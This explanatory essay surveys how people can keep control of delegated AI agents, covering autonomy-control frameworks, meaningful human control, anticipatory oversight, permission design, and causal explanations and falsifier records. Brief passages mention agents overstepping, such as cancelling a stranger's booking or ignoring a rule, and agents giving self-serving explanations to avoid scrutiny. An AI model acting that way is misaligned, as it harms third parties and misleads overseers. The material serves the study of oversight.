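Even an agent that asks for help at the right moments needs someone to answer, and the delegator may be asleep or in a meeting. Some researchers therefore look for ways to keep control without a person present while the agent works. They argue that autonomy and control are separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both.

### Two dimensions instead of one

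The older view treats autonomy and control as opposite ends of one scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation, in which each step up leaves more decisions to the computer and fewer to the person. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Feng and colleagues' five-level scale of user roles has a similar structure.

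Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" and gives automation and human control an axis each. One of his examples is a device that delivers pain medicine to hospital patients, which designers could build in four ways:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents doses too close together | The patient squeezes a trigger, the machine works out a suitable dose, and a hospital centre monitors hundreds of devices |
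| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and body sensors |

The machine in the bottom right has plenty of data, but its sensors can't measure the patient's pain. In the top-right design, the patient supplies that information and the machine prevents an overdose.

Shneiderman doesn't think every system should combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to inflate without waiting for human approval, and people who play the piano don't want a machine to play it for them. He also thinks designers can go too far with either automation or human control. Boeing's designers were so confident in an automatic system on the 737 MAX that the manual didn't mention it, and the company didn't train pilots to override it. But pilots can also have too much control, so aircraft keep them from engaging reverse thrust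 until the landing gear detects the ground.

These examples show that control and automation can both be high, but mostly because they apply to different decisions. The patient decides when to have a dose, and the machine sets its size. A lift passenger chooses the floor and leaves everything else to the lift. Any single decision still involves a trade-off between them, unless the person can reverse the result.

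A lift passenger has enough control by choosing the floor, because the lift can do very little on the way there. Andrew Bird also chose the outcome when he asked his agent for a pilates class, but the agent's method involved a stranger's booking. Shneiderman accepts that standardized settings such as lift shafts are easier, and he places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier. He also calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, it is hard to dispute a designer's claim to have achieved high levels of both.

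In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) describe systems along two axes, autonomy and agency, and define agency as what the system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level of agency, a system only works with text it is given. At the highest, it makes payments or submits final documents. They argue that designers can't choose the two levels independently, because an agent with more autonomy has fewer people correcting its errors and so can't safely be allowed to do as much.

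An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries on an internal page can run with almost no supervision because it can't alter any official record. An agent that handles a whole procurement process, writing to official records at every step, is the hardest kind to deploy. Safin and Balta draw curves joining equally workable combinations of autonomy and agency, and expect better models to make more combinations workable. The curves are sketches that aren't based on measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Although autonomy and control are separate dimensions in principle, a delegator who wants to stop supervising usually has to limit what the agent can do.

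### Tracking and tracing

Limits don't determine how an agent uses the freedom they leave it. A theory about this came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. Some critics of autonomous weapons have since insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

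Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that such a decision is neither enough for control nor always necessary. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but controls very little. It is at least conceivable that a commander who understood a weapon, and used it only where it would behave as intended, could control an attack that nobody approved at the last moment. They propose two necessary conditions:

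- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or facts were different, the system would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them responsible.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well.

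An office example shows how an unsupervised system could meet both conditions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies, scheduling meetings, declining minor requests and passing on whatever needs her attention. If she reviewed every action, delegating would save her no time, but if she only looked at overall patterns, she could easily miss a breach of confidence.

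Suppose a journalist writes to a researcher about a result her group hasn't published, and her agent declines to discuss it. This counts as tracking only if the agent's reply depends on the researcher's reasons. That means it would have sent a link if the paper had come out the day before, waited if she had asked everyone to stay quiet until a press conference, and answered a co-author who asked the same question. Tracing holds if she knows how the agent decides what is confidential and roughly how it goes wrong, and accepts that people will blame her for a leak. If both conditions hold, the agent can be under her control even if she was asleep when the message arrived.

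Baum and colleagues call the supervisor's role anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, she sets out a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must come back to her. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues base this partly on Sheridan's later account, in which supervisors plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene and learn. With an autonomous agent, the supervisor does most of her work before and after the task.

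They also hold the group leader responsible for what the agent does even when she isn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This gives her a strong reason to write a careful agenda, but no guidance on what to put in it.

An agenda can fail when it is written, when it is translated into the system, when the agent is supposed to follow it, or when someone later inspects what the agent did. The group leader might forget to mention unpublished results. The system might turn "unpublished" into "not on our website", or the agent might ignore the rule. The group leader might also read the log and miss the leak.

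### Why tracking is hard to verify

Whether a system tracks someone's reasons depends partly on what it would do in situations that haven't happened, which a log of past actions can't show. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and also classified new pictures correctly. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

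The correspondence agent could have the same fault. It might decline to discuss an unpublished result because the result is confidential, or because it turns away every journalist. The log would look the same in either case until the group wanted publicity, when an agent that turns away every journalist would still refuse.

The group leader could test for this by sending the agent pairs of messages that differ in a single fact and checking whether the reply changes when it should. Two enquiries from journalists, one about a published result and one about an unpublished one, would distinguish between the two explanations. But she can only vary the facts she thinks of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the wolf classifier to be right "in a great variety of possible worlds", and accept that in practice someone has to set a threshold for reliability.

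Testing one action at a time can also miss the reasons behind the whole task. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, from distal reasons, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond correctly to every reason to brake, merge or give way and still ignore its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The correspondence agent might likewise send fifty replies that are each acceptable but together suggest that the group doesn't want to work with anyone.

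Even a perfect test would need a standard to test against, and the theory leaves much of that standard open. The relevant reasons may be those of a user, a designer or a legislator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car should follow the traffic rules set by public authority, possibly ignoring the driver's interpretation of them. The reasons can also be bad ones. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it in their sense, which is why he is to blame.

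Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to use in policy or legislation. They also report that the United States has criticized the concept as subjective and ambiguous. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the concept to scientific research, finds it unclear whether control in the original account comes in degrees. This matters to people who delegate tasks because they usually want to know whether they have enough control.

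*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tries to measure control by combining data on how drivers behave in partially automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. The behavioural data matter because Zhang and colleagues' chat experiment showed that people can feel more in control when they have less of it.

### Dividing authority by task

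If a delegator can't verify that an agent tracks all her reasons, she can arrange the work so that fewer of them matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a separate lane where it never meets any.

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends matching an agent's authority to the characteristics of each task. The most useful characteristics here are verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to check the result), reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects) and criticality (how bad a failure would be). Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending it to an outsider is not. The delegator also has to choose whether to monitor the agent continuously, at regular intervals, or only when a particular event triggers an alert.

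When a task is routine and easy to reverse, the agent can have standing permission to do it. When the stakes are high, it should get access only for the immediate task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. If part of a task is too hard to verify, the delegator should divide it into smaller parts until each can be checked. An agent that hands part of its work to another agent should pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

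The shop owner from the earlier example could use this scheme for her suppliers' invoices. She decides that her agent may draft and file but not send or pay. "File" here means storing a document in a folder. Submitting a tax filing would be a different matter, since Safin and Balta put final submissions in the same class as payments, as actions that are costly to undo. Her division of the work might look like this:

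| Step | Easy to verify? | Reversible? | Cost of a mistake | Who may do it | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the invoice | Yes | Yes | Low | Agent | A monthly sample |
| Compare it with the order | Yes, if there is an order | Yes | Medium | Agent | An alert if they differ |
| Draft a query to the supplier | Yes | Yes | Low | Agent | None until she opens it |
| Send the query | Yes | No | Medium | Owner | She reads it first |
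| Prepare the payment | Yes | Yes | Low until she pays | Agent | An alert if the bank details are new |
| Pay | Yes | Rarely | High | Owner | She approves each payment |

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she gets 40 invoices a week and used to spend six minutes on each, or four hours in total. If she now needs one minute to check and release a prepared payment, she spends 40 minutes. She still approves every payment, but she saves more than three hours a week because the agent does all the work before approval.

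The arrangement can still fail at the step the owner kept for herself. If someone sends a convincing forgery, the agent may prepare a payment to the forger, and the owner may approve it as readily as the developers in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes adding "cognitive friction", which means the software would require more effort from a reviewer when a case is uncertain, perhaps by asking for a written justification. Routine cases should go through easily, because people who get too many alerts stop reading them. The alert about new bank details is probably the most valuable row in the table for the shop owner, provided she then phones the supplier on a number she already has.

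She also needs a way to enforce the limits, because an instruction not to pay anyone works only if the agent follows it. Safin and Balta prefer what they call tool fencing, in which the tool rejects forbidden requests whatever the model attempts. They also recommend write staging, in which the agent can only create a pending entry that someone has to confirm. Many banks' payment systems could support this, but it wouldn't help if the agent also had a browser logged in to her account.

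Whether a step is reversible depends on the setting. If her accountant's software copies everything in the invoice folder into a tax return, filing an invoice is no longer harmless. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organization whose agent classifies incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They count these emails as reversible because the recipients can correct a mistake. The DeepMind framework lists sending an external email as an example of an irreversible action. The two don't really conflict, because a colleague can send back a misdirected email, but a stranger may already have read it.

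The same organization shows how supervision can be reduced as evidence accumulates. At first, the design required an expert to approve every email. Once the classifier was accurate enough, the organization dropped this step and had the agent refer only low-confidence cases to an expert. This saves effort, but the expert never sees a document that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

Mateescu adds that the delegator has to be able to suspend or withdraw the authority she gave, and that she should have given it deliberately, not just by leaving a default setting unchanged. She also has to stay capable of judging the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests occasionally giving people tasks that an agent would otherwise do, so that they keep their skills. The shop owner could match a few invoices by hand each month, which would also serve as her monthly sample.

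This framework is a design proposal, and much of it concerns future markets in which agents hire one another. Most of its measures are ones that banks and offices have long applied to employees. They work best when someone can list the steps beforehand, as with invoices.

AI companies make similar decisions about entire models. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had withdrawn a long-running model from internal use and later restored it under monitoring. The company thus made the model's freedom to work for long stretches depend on the controls around it. The monitoring gives control only if someone can stop the model before it does damage, and a company's account of its own decision is weak evidence that anyone can.

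### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that good design cannot make every level of autonomy acceptable. According to Safin and Balta's summary of the argument, risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, and semi-autonomous agents that leave people meaningful oversight balance risks and benefits better than fully autonomous ones.

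One reply is that risk doesn't depend on autonomy alone. The agent that scans legislation all day can do little harm despite being highly autonomous, while a program that transfers money whenever its user clicks a button can do a lot with almost no autonomy. Shneiderman's airbag is a harder case for Mitchell and colleagues, because requiring a person to approve its deployment would make it more dangerous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further and argue that higher levels of autonomy "can and should be combined with human control and responsibility".

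These replies count against a general rule that more autonomy means more risk. They provide less support for giving an agent both full autonomy and wide permissions. If two agents have the same permissions, the one that works without review is usually riskier, unless review does more harm than good. Even the DeepMind framework, which is much more favorable to delegation, says that people would have to trust fully autonomous agents with moral decisions. It describes current agents as severely lacking in that respect and calls it doubtful that people will ever choose to permit fully autonomous ones. The shop owner's agent isn't fully autonomous in this sense, so she could agree with Mitchell and colleagues and keep using it.

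Researchers also disagree about what kind of control people should have over the agents they do use. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) compare supervision, in which a person watches the system and corrects it, with teaming, in which control comes from people and machines working together. They favour teaming, at least for systems built on general-purpose models, whose behaviour is hard to specify in advance. Shneiderman rejects the idea of teaming. He says that computers are not teammates or collaborators and should support what people do.

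The shop owner doesn't need a teammate to file invoices, because she can list the steps and check the results. Teaming is more attractive for a task like the research group's correspondence, where no list of rules will cover everything and the agent has to understand what the rules are for. A manager can ask a human assistant whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent may answer the same question well, but this doesn't guarantee that the conversation has changed how it will act.

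## What is shared causal understanding, and how can it be built?

The proposal of a shared causal understanding is that a person and an AI agent should agree on what causes what, and on why the agent acts, wherever the task depends on it. A manager who asks an assistant why something matters is similarly checking whether they both expect the same consequences from the same actions. The term isn't settled, and the parts of the proposal come from research on causal models, explanations, robots and teamwork.

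### Same records, different predictions

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent look after its web server. In hours when the server has far more work waiting than usual, customers see many more error messages. The agent believes the high load causes the errors, so it restarts the server, which clears the waiting work and keeps the load normal for the next hour.

The engineer who delegated the job blames last week's software update. She believes it contains a faulty routine that runs during some hours and causes both the higher load and the errors. If she is right, a restart lowers the load but starts the same faulty software again.

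In this made-up example, the load is high in 30% of hours. Customers get errors in 80% of those hours and in 10% of the others. The agent's explanation fits these figures, and so does the engineer's if the routine runs in exactly the hours when the load is high.

A structural causal model makes the disagreement precise. It consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable from its direct causes. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write the equations as

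xᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, εᵢ),

where Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of xᵢ, and εᵢ for whatever affects it from outside the model. In the agent's model, errors depend on load and chance. In the engineer's model, load depends on the faulty routine, errors depend on the routine and chance, and load has no effect on errors.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. To work out its effect, one replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Researchers write do(load = normal) for making the load normal, to distinguish it from merely observing that the load is normal. The two models agree about everything the engineer can observe and disagree about what she can do:

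| Question | Agent's model | Engineer's model |
|---|---|---|
| How often do errors come with high load? | 80% | 80% |
| How often do errors come with normal load? | 10% | 10% |
| In an hour of high load, how likely are errors after a restart? | 10% | 80% |
| In an hour of high load, how likely are errors after someone removes the update? | 80% | 10% |

To settle the dispute, someone has to know more about the mechanism or intervene, because more records of the same kind would not be enough. In Lange and Kording's example, the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Even data on many more students would not show that a struggling student should spend less time on them. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses interventions to distinguish between causal graphs that fit the same observations.

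A single restart would give the engineer substantial evidence about which model is right. Errors after the restart would be eight times as likely under her model as under the agent's (80% against 10%). A restart without errors would be 4.5 times as likely under the agent's model as under hers (90% against 20%). Errors after each of two restarts would favour her model by 64 to 1.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose the agent restarted the server at noon on Tuesday, when the load was high, and no errors followed. Would there have been errors without the restart? Lange and Kording describe three steps for answering such a question:

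1. Start from what happened, which here is a restart and no errors.
2. Use it to infer the outside influences. On the agent's model, this can't have been one of the unlucky 10% of hours that produce errors even at normal load.
3. Change the one thing in question and keep those influences as they were. Of the remaining 90% of hours, those that would produce errors at high load make up 70 points, so the answer is 70/90, or about 78%.

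The calculation assumes that an hour that happens to produce errors at normal load would also produce them at high load. On the engineer's model, load doesn't affect errors, so there would have been none on Tuesday anyway. She would attribute their absence to luck, whereas the agent would attribute it to the restart.

### Four things to share

The dispute about the server concerns the world. Person and agent can agree about the world and still misunderstand each other in other ways.

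The engineer also needs a model of the agent. She might accept that load causes errors and assume that the agent restarts the server only when the load is high. If it also restarts it whenever the error count passes ten, it will surprise her, perhaps during the busiest hour of a sale. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of how robots can explain themselves, lists the questions that people ask a robot about its behavior. Some are about what it is going to do, how, and why. Harder ones are about actions it didn't take, such as, phrased from the robot's point of view, "Why did I do this instead of that?"

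The agent in turn needs a model of the engineer's aims. It may know that a restart would empty customers' shopping baskets but not that she would rather put up with some errors than lose the baskets. Andrew Bird's booking agent seems to have failed in this way. It was right about how the gym's system worked but acted as if he didn't care about the stranger.

Finally, they need a common level of detail. The agent might track hundreds of measurements, while the engineer thinks about "load" and "the update". She can't use an explanation that refers to every measurement, and her instruction to "keep the load down" is ambiguous if the agent distinguishes five kinds of load. Each of her words has to correspond to something specific the agent measures.

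A practical test for all of these is whether the person and the agent give the same answers to the what-if questions the task depends on. For the server, the questions would include what a restart does to errors and to baskets, and what the agent would do if errors continued afterwards. The answers need to match only closely enough to lead to the same choice. If the agent expected errors in 10% of hours after a restart and the engineer expected 15%, both would still restart the server.

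They can pass this test without having the same diagram in mind, or any diagram. The test is harder to apply to an open-ended errand than to a server, because the engineer can't list the questions as easily. Two parties can also agree and both be wrong, so they sometimes need to check their answers against what happens in practice, as with the trial restarts. And since a good answer doesn't guarantee good behaviour, the engineer has to compare the answers with the behaviour.

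To reach agreement, either the person or the agent may have to change their mind. Marfil and colleagues want robots to share their explanations with people, and to add an explanation to their own knowledge once people have validated it. In the server example, the results of the trial restarts should determine who changes their mind.

### Why causes matter for control

Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, ask how people can keep their autonomy and control as they delegate more decisions to digital assistants. They argue that the relevant concepts are causal. A person wants an agent to influence the world in good ways and to respond to instructions, and influence and response are both causal relations. Harm depends on how an action affected someone's well-being, and manipulation depends on how it affected someone's behaviour. Calling a system an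 agent also implies that its goals cause its behaviour.

If they are right, a delegator who knows only which things tend to occur together can't tell whether she has control. She controls the restarts if changing her instruction would change what the agent does, and that is a claim about an intervention. This is a good argument for analysing agents in causal terms, but it doesn't show that every delegator has to do the analysis herself.

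In *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, Hattab (2026) calls the usual focus on trustworthy AI a distraction. He argues that designers should preserve the user's causal control, meaning the ability to form an intention, act on it and understand the result. The main cautionary example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators saw the message "Malfunction 54", which gave them no useful information. They were used to frequent minor faults, so they gave the dose again.

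Hattab also criticizes the most common tools for explaining AI systems, which score how much each input contributed to an output. If "fever" gets a high score in a diagnostic system, a doctor still doesn't know whether the fever caused the patient's condition or something else caused both. The engineer would have the same problem, because a tool that explained an error forecast would give load a high score under either model of the server.

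Hattab's proposed alternative has three layers. The bottom layer is an engine that estimates causal relations and tracks how uncertain they are. The middle layer turns these estimates into statements such as "to change this outcome, you must intervene on A", and warns the user if the input is unlike any the system has processed. The top layer is an interface where the user can override a decision, rule out a piece of evidence or test another hypothesis. Hattab compares it to a cockpit rather than a dashboard, and would judge it by whether person and system together reach their goal safely, regardless of how much users say they trust it.

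Current methods can't supply the bottom layer in all the clinical settings Hattab has in mind. Much of the data companies hold comes from observation alone, so a system could present "causal mirages" as fact. Hattab also expects experts to need training in causal inference. The design needs a person present, so it suits a doctor who makes each decision with a system's help better than the engineer, who delegated the server so that she could do something else.

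Research on human teams suggests how understanding could reduce the need for supervision. Psychologists call team members' common understanding of their task and of one another a *shared mental model*. It lets them anticipate what the others will do or need. In an experiment published by Mathieu and colleagues in 2000, 56 pairs of students flew missions in a combat flight simulator. Pairs with more similar mental models worked together better and performed better. The experimenters measured how similar the models were but didn't control it, so differences in ability could explain part of the result.

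People in a team also start with much in common, including a rough idea of what other people object to. A person and an AI agent may have to build that common ground deliberately. Marfil and colleagues cite two surveys arguing that real communication needs technology that lets a person and a robot understand each other's internal state. The robot would have to both explain itself and estimate what the person is thinking.

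### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

An agent can share causal understanding only if it has some. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The result holds regardless of how developers built or trained the agent.

The measure of adaptation is regret, which is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible policy. The changes it must adapt to are "local interventions", which alter a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent has to do well under all of these and under random mixtures of them. If its regret is always zero, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can work out the causal graph and the probabilities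 for every variable that influences the agent's utility. If the regret is small, the observer gets an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

Their proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best choice changes. In a simple version of the server example, suppose the agent only has to forecast whether customers will get errors in the next hour, and can't see the load. Someone tells it that the staff will break the website on purpose with probability p, which makes errors certain, and will otherwise restart the server. An agent that blames the load expects errors after 10% of restarts, so it should start forecasting errors once p passes 44%. An agent that shares the engineer's model expects them after 31% (80% of the hours when the routine runs and 10% of the rest), so it should switch at about 28%. An observer who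 finds the switching point can tell which model the agent uses without asking it.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. She has to judge their risk at once, without trying out decisions to see what happens. To do this well for many different treatments, she must know how each one affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system would need similar knowledge to do as well.

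The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, since an agent that should always do the same thing has nothing to learn. It holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting which choice is best. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes their result stronger, because anything the agent must know for this easier task it must also know when it isn't told.

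The result also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment on which its success depends, which excludes most delegated work. A forecast of errors meets this condition, but a restart doesn't, because it is meant to change whether errors occur. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

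Even with that extension, the theorem doesn't show that any particular agent understands causes, because it applies to agents that cope with interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than most delegators could verify. Being useful for many tasks doesn't show causal understanding either. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent that writes reports, answers customers and restarts servers may therefore lack the causal knowledge it would need after an unusual update.

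The theorem also covers only what influences the agent's own utility. If that utility doesn't depend on shopping baskets, the agent can be perfectly robust by its own standard without knowing how restarts affect them. And the causal model may exist only in the sense that an observer could reconstruct it from enough of the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt hope that future methods will extract such models efficiently, so that people can learn from systems that control things humans don't yet understand.

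### What formal models leave out

Lange and Kording agree that people understand the world through causes, but argue that structural causal models miss much of how people reason about them. The usual framework describes a situation with one graph whose arrows never form a loop, while people build small models as they need them. For example, almost anyone can say what would happen if a balloon fell on a porcupine, even if they have never seen it happen, because they know that needles burst balloons and that quills resemble needles.

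Such analogies are awkward to express in the standard framework, which often assumes that learning about one mechanism reveals nothing about another. Someone in a dark, unfamiliar room who finds a button where she expected a switch will guess that it works the lights. An engineer would guess that a new kind of server behaves much like the old one. If the agent draws different analogies from the engineer, they may disagree about the new server even if they agree about every server they have seen.

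A ring of dominoes poses a different difficulty because each domino can knock over either neighbour, so the direction of cause and effect depends on which one somebody pushes and which way. People understand this easily, but no single graph without loops describes it. People also change the level of detail to suit their purpose. A cyclist thinks of her bicycle as transport until she gets a flat tyre, and then she thinks about its parts.

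The framework also assumes that someone can intervene on one part of a system without changing the rest. Critics cited by Lange and Kording reply that this is impossible in many real systems. For example, restarting a server lowers its load but may also clear its memory. If the errors then stop, the cause could have been a memory fault that is in neither the agent's model nor the engineer's.

These objections count more against requiring person and agent to share one complete causal diagram than against the what-if test. Lange and Kording treat any model as causal if it distinguishes acting from observing, and they think a useful approximate model is often a better aim than the true one. They also accept that structural causal models work well in fields like medicine and economics, where experts have already chosen and measured the variables. A server with good logs comes close to meeting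 that condition, unlike a research group's correspondence.

Their account also gives a reason to be cautious about the human's causal judgments, since people readily see causes that aren't there. Someone who hears a loud noise just as a light goes out may briefly think the noise put it out. The engineer might be making the same mistake about the update, because she noticed the errors in the week after it.

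### Explanations from a causal model

An agent that learns by trial and error can become good at a task without learning any explicit model of its surroundings. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, wanted such agents to answer the questions "why?" and "why not?". They build a causal model alongside the agent, in three steps:

1. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which, and labels the arrows with the agent's actions.
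2. While the agent trains, a program saves what happened after each action and uses it to estimate the equations for that action.
3. When someone asks a question, the program traces the arrows from the action to the agent's goal and turns the result into a sentence.

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. An explanation of why the agent built supply depots could list every link between the depots and winning. On a large causal graph, that list would overwhelm people, so the explanation gives only the beginning and end of the chain: the agent built to increase the number of depots because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

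To answer a "why not?" question, the program works out the conditions under which the other action would have been the better choice and reports how they differ from the actual conditions. In the example, someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The agent had one supply depot, and the program calculates that barracks would have made sense with three. So the answer mentions depots and leaves out everything that would have been the same in both cases.

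In the server example, the engineer might ask why the agent didn't remove the update. She might learn that it restarted the server to reduce the load, because its goal was fewer errors. That answer would show her which causal link she disputes.

But an explanation can include only the causes that the developer put in the graph. If the developer left out the update, the program would still estimate an effect of load on errors from the records, and the explanation would sound just as confident. The agent also doesn't use this causal model to choose its actions, so an explanation could fit a choice without giving the actual reason for it. Madumal and colleagues therefore check whether the model can predict the agent's next action. In their study with 120 people, explanations from the causal model helped people predict the agent's actions better than other explanations did, although the effect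 on trust wasn't statistically significant.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas, 2023) presents a method called CEMA. It requires a model that can simulate how a situation might develop, with probabilities for the outcomes, but no fixed graph. CEMA uses the simulation to create counterfactual worlds, finds the causes that mattered most to the agent's decision, and states them in ordinary language. Gyevnar and colleagues tested it on simulated self-driving cars and report that it identified the right causes even with many other vehicles around.

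For the server, a method of this kind might simulate Tuesday morning many times with different loads, error counts and updates, and see which changes go with a different decision by the agent. Nobody would have to draw a causal diagram. But the simulation would still have to model the effects of restarts correctly, so the engineer's dispute with the agent could become a dispute about the simulator.

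### Learning about the agent by experiment

Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, treat the agent as a black box and run experiments on it. Their software, the agent assessment module, requires only that the agent can carry out a list of instructions in a simulator. The agent doesn't have to explain itself or know its user's preferred vocabulary.

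The user first defines a vocabulary of terms, such as "the truck is at this place" or "this place is blue", and the agent supplies the names of its actions. The module then chooses a starting situation and a series of actions, has the agent carry them out in the simulator, and checks the result. It repeats this until it can describe, in the user's vocabulary, what each action requires and what it changes.

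The module uses two kinds of intervention. It varies the starting situation to learn what must be true before an action can work, and it sets the action itself to learn the action's effects. Suppose a robot can drive a truck from one place to another. The module might find a situation in which this works and then change only the colour of the starting place. If the truck still arrives, colour isn't a requirement. If the module instead puts the truck somewhere else and the action fails, the truck's location is a requirement.

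Past records alone can mislead, as they could with the correspondence agent. Someone studying a delivery robot that has only been given blue crates might conclude that it can't deliver crates of other colours, but one experiment with a red crate would show that it can.

Users don't need to know which questions the module asks, so the method could save a delegator a lot of work. But Verma and Srivastava's results apply to settings that don't change, where everything relevant is visible and each action always has the same effect. The server meets none of these conditions, since the faulty routine is hidden and errors depend partly on chance.

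The model also describes what the agent can do, not what it will choose to do. A module that tested Bird's agent might have given a useful warning that the agent could cancel other people's bookings, but only if the vocabulary had included "another person's booking". As with the missing features that Milli and colleagues studied, the method can't reveal anything that its vocabulary leaves out.

### Records that state what would change the choice

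Agents built on language models can easily describe their reasons in words, but these explanations are hard to rely on. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) distinguishes language that gets someone to act from language that helps someone understand. A problem arises when an agent's apparent explanation serves only to win approval. For example, an agent might report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report would read the same whether the agent had a good reason for that choice or wanted to avoid further questions.

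A good reason implies a condition under which the agent would have chosen differently. If it kept the newer file because the older one referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, it should have kept the older one had that part still been there. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice in delegated work should come with such a condition, in a form that a third party can test. The records have five parts, which the server agent might fill in like this:

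| Part of the record | What the server agent might write |
|---|---|
| Options | Restart the server, remove the update, or alert the engineer |
| Recommendation | Restart the server |
| Rationale | Errors rise with load, and a restart brings the load down |
| Confidence | Medium, because no one has tested whether load causes the errors |
| Falsifier | If errors continue after a restart while the load is normal, remove the update instead |

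The engineer can see from the rationale that she and the agent disagree, and she can tell from the falsifier what would settle the disagreement. She doesn't need to draw a graph or read the agent's code.

An agent may write whatever looks convincing in its record, so Lumbroso adds a reconstruction test. A second reader, who can be a person or another model, sees only the record. Someone then proposes a change to the task, and the reader predicts whether the agent would still make the same choice. To check the prediction, the testers give the same version of the model both the original task and the changed one, without showing it the earlier record, and compare its choices with what the reader predicted.

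Lumbroso's worked example concerns how a mobile app should keep its users logged in. The record recommends short-lived digital passes that the app renews, over a central session that the server checks at each request. It names two conditions that would reverse the choice: a security rule that blocking a user must take effect at the next request, or a decision to replace the mobile app with a website. A reader could make these predictions:

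| Change to the task | Prediction from the record |
|---|---|
| Security staff require blocking to take effect at the next request | The choice switches to the central session |
| The company adds a website and keeps the mobile app | The choice is open again |
| The team has built this kind of renewal before | The choice stays the same, with more confidence |
| The app gets a new colour scheme | The choice stays the same |

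The colour scheme is a control. If changing it altered the agent's choice, that choice would either depend on something missing from the record or vary at random. If the security rule didn't alter the choice, the stated condition might not affect the agent's decision, or the model might have found a way to adapt the first option. Lumbroso treats a failed prediction as a reason to investigate, because the failure alone doesn't show what went wrong.

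This is close to the what-if test, because it checks whether a person who has read the agent's reasons can predict what the agent would do in other circumstances. But it mainly tests the reader's understanding of the agent. If the agent wrongly attributes the website's errors to load, and says so, a reader could predict the agent's actions perfectly while the website kept failing.

Scoring also needs a baseline, because a reader who always predicted "no change" would agree with two of the four predictions in the table without reading anything. Testers would therefore have to compare readers who have the record with readers who have only the finished work. Lumbroso says this comparison is necessary but hasn't yet made it, and nobody has run the reconstruction test on the paper's cases, including the app. More than a thousand records from about seventy projects are available for a larger trial.

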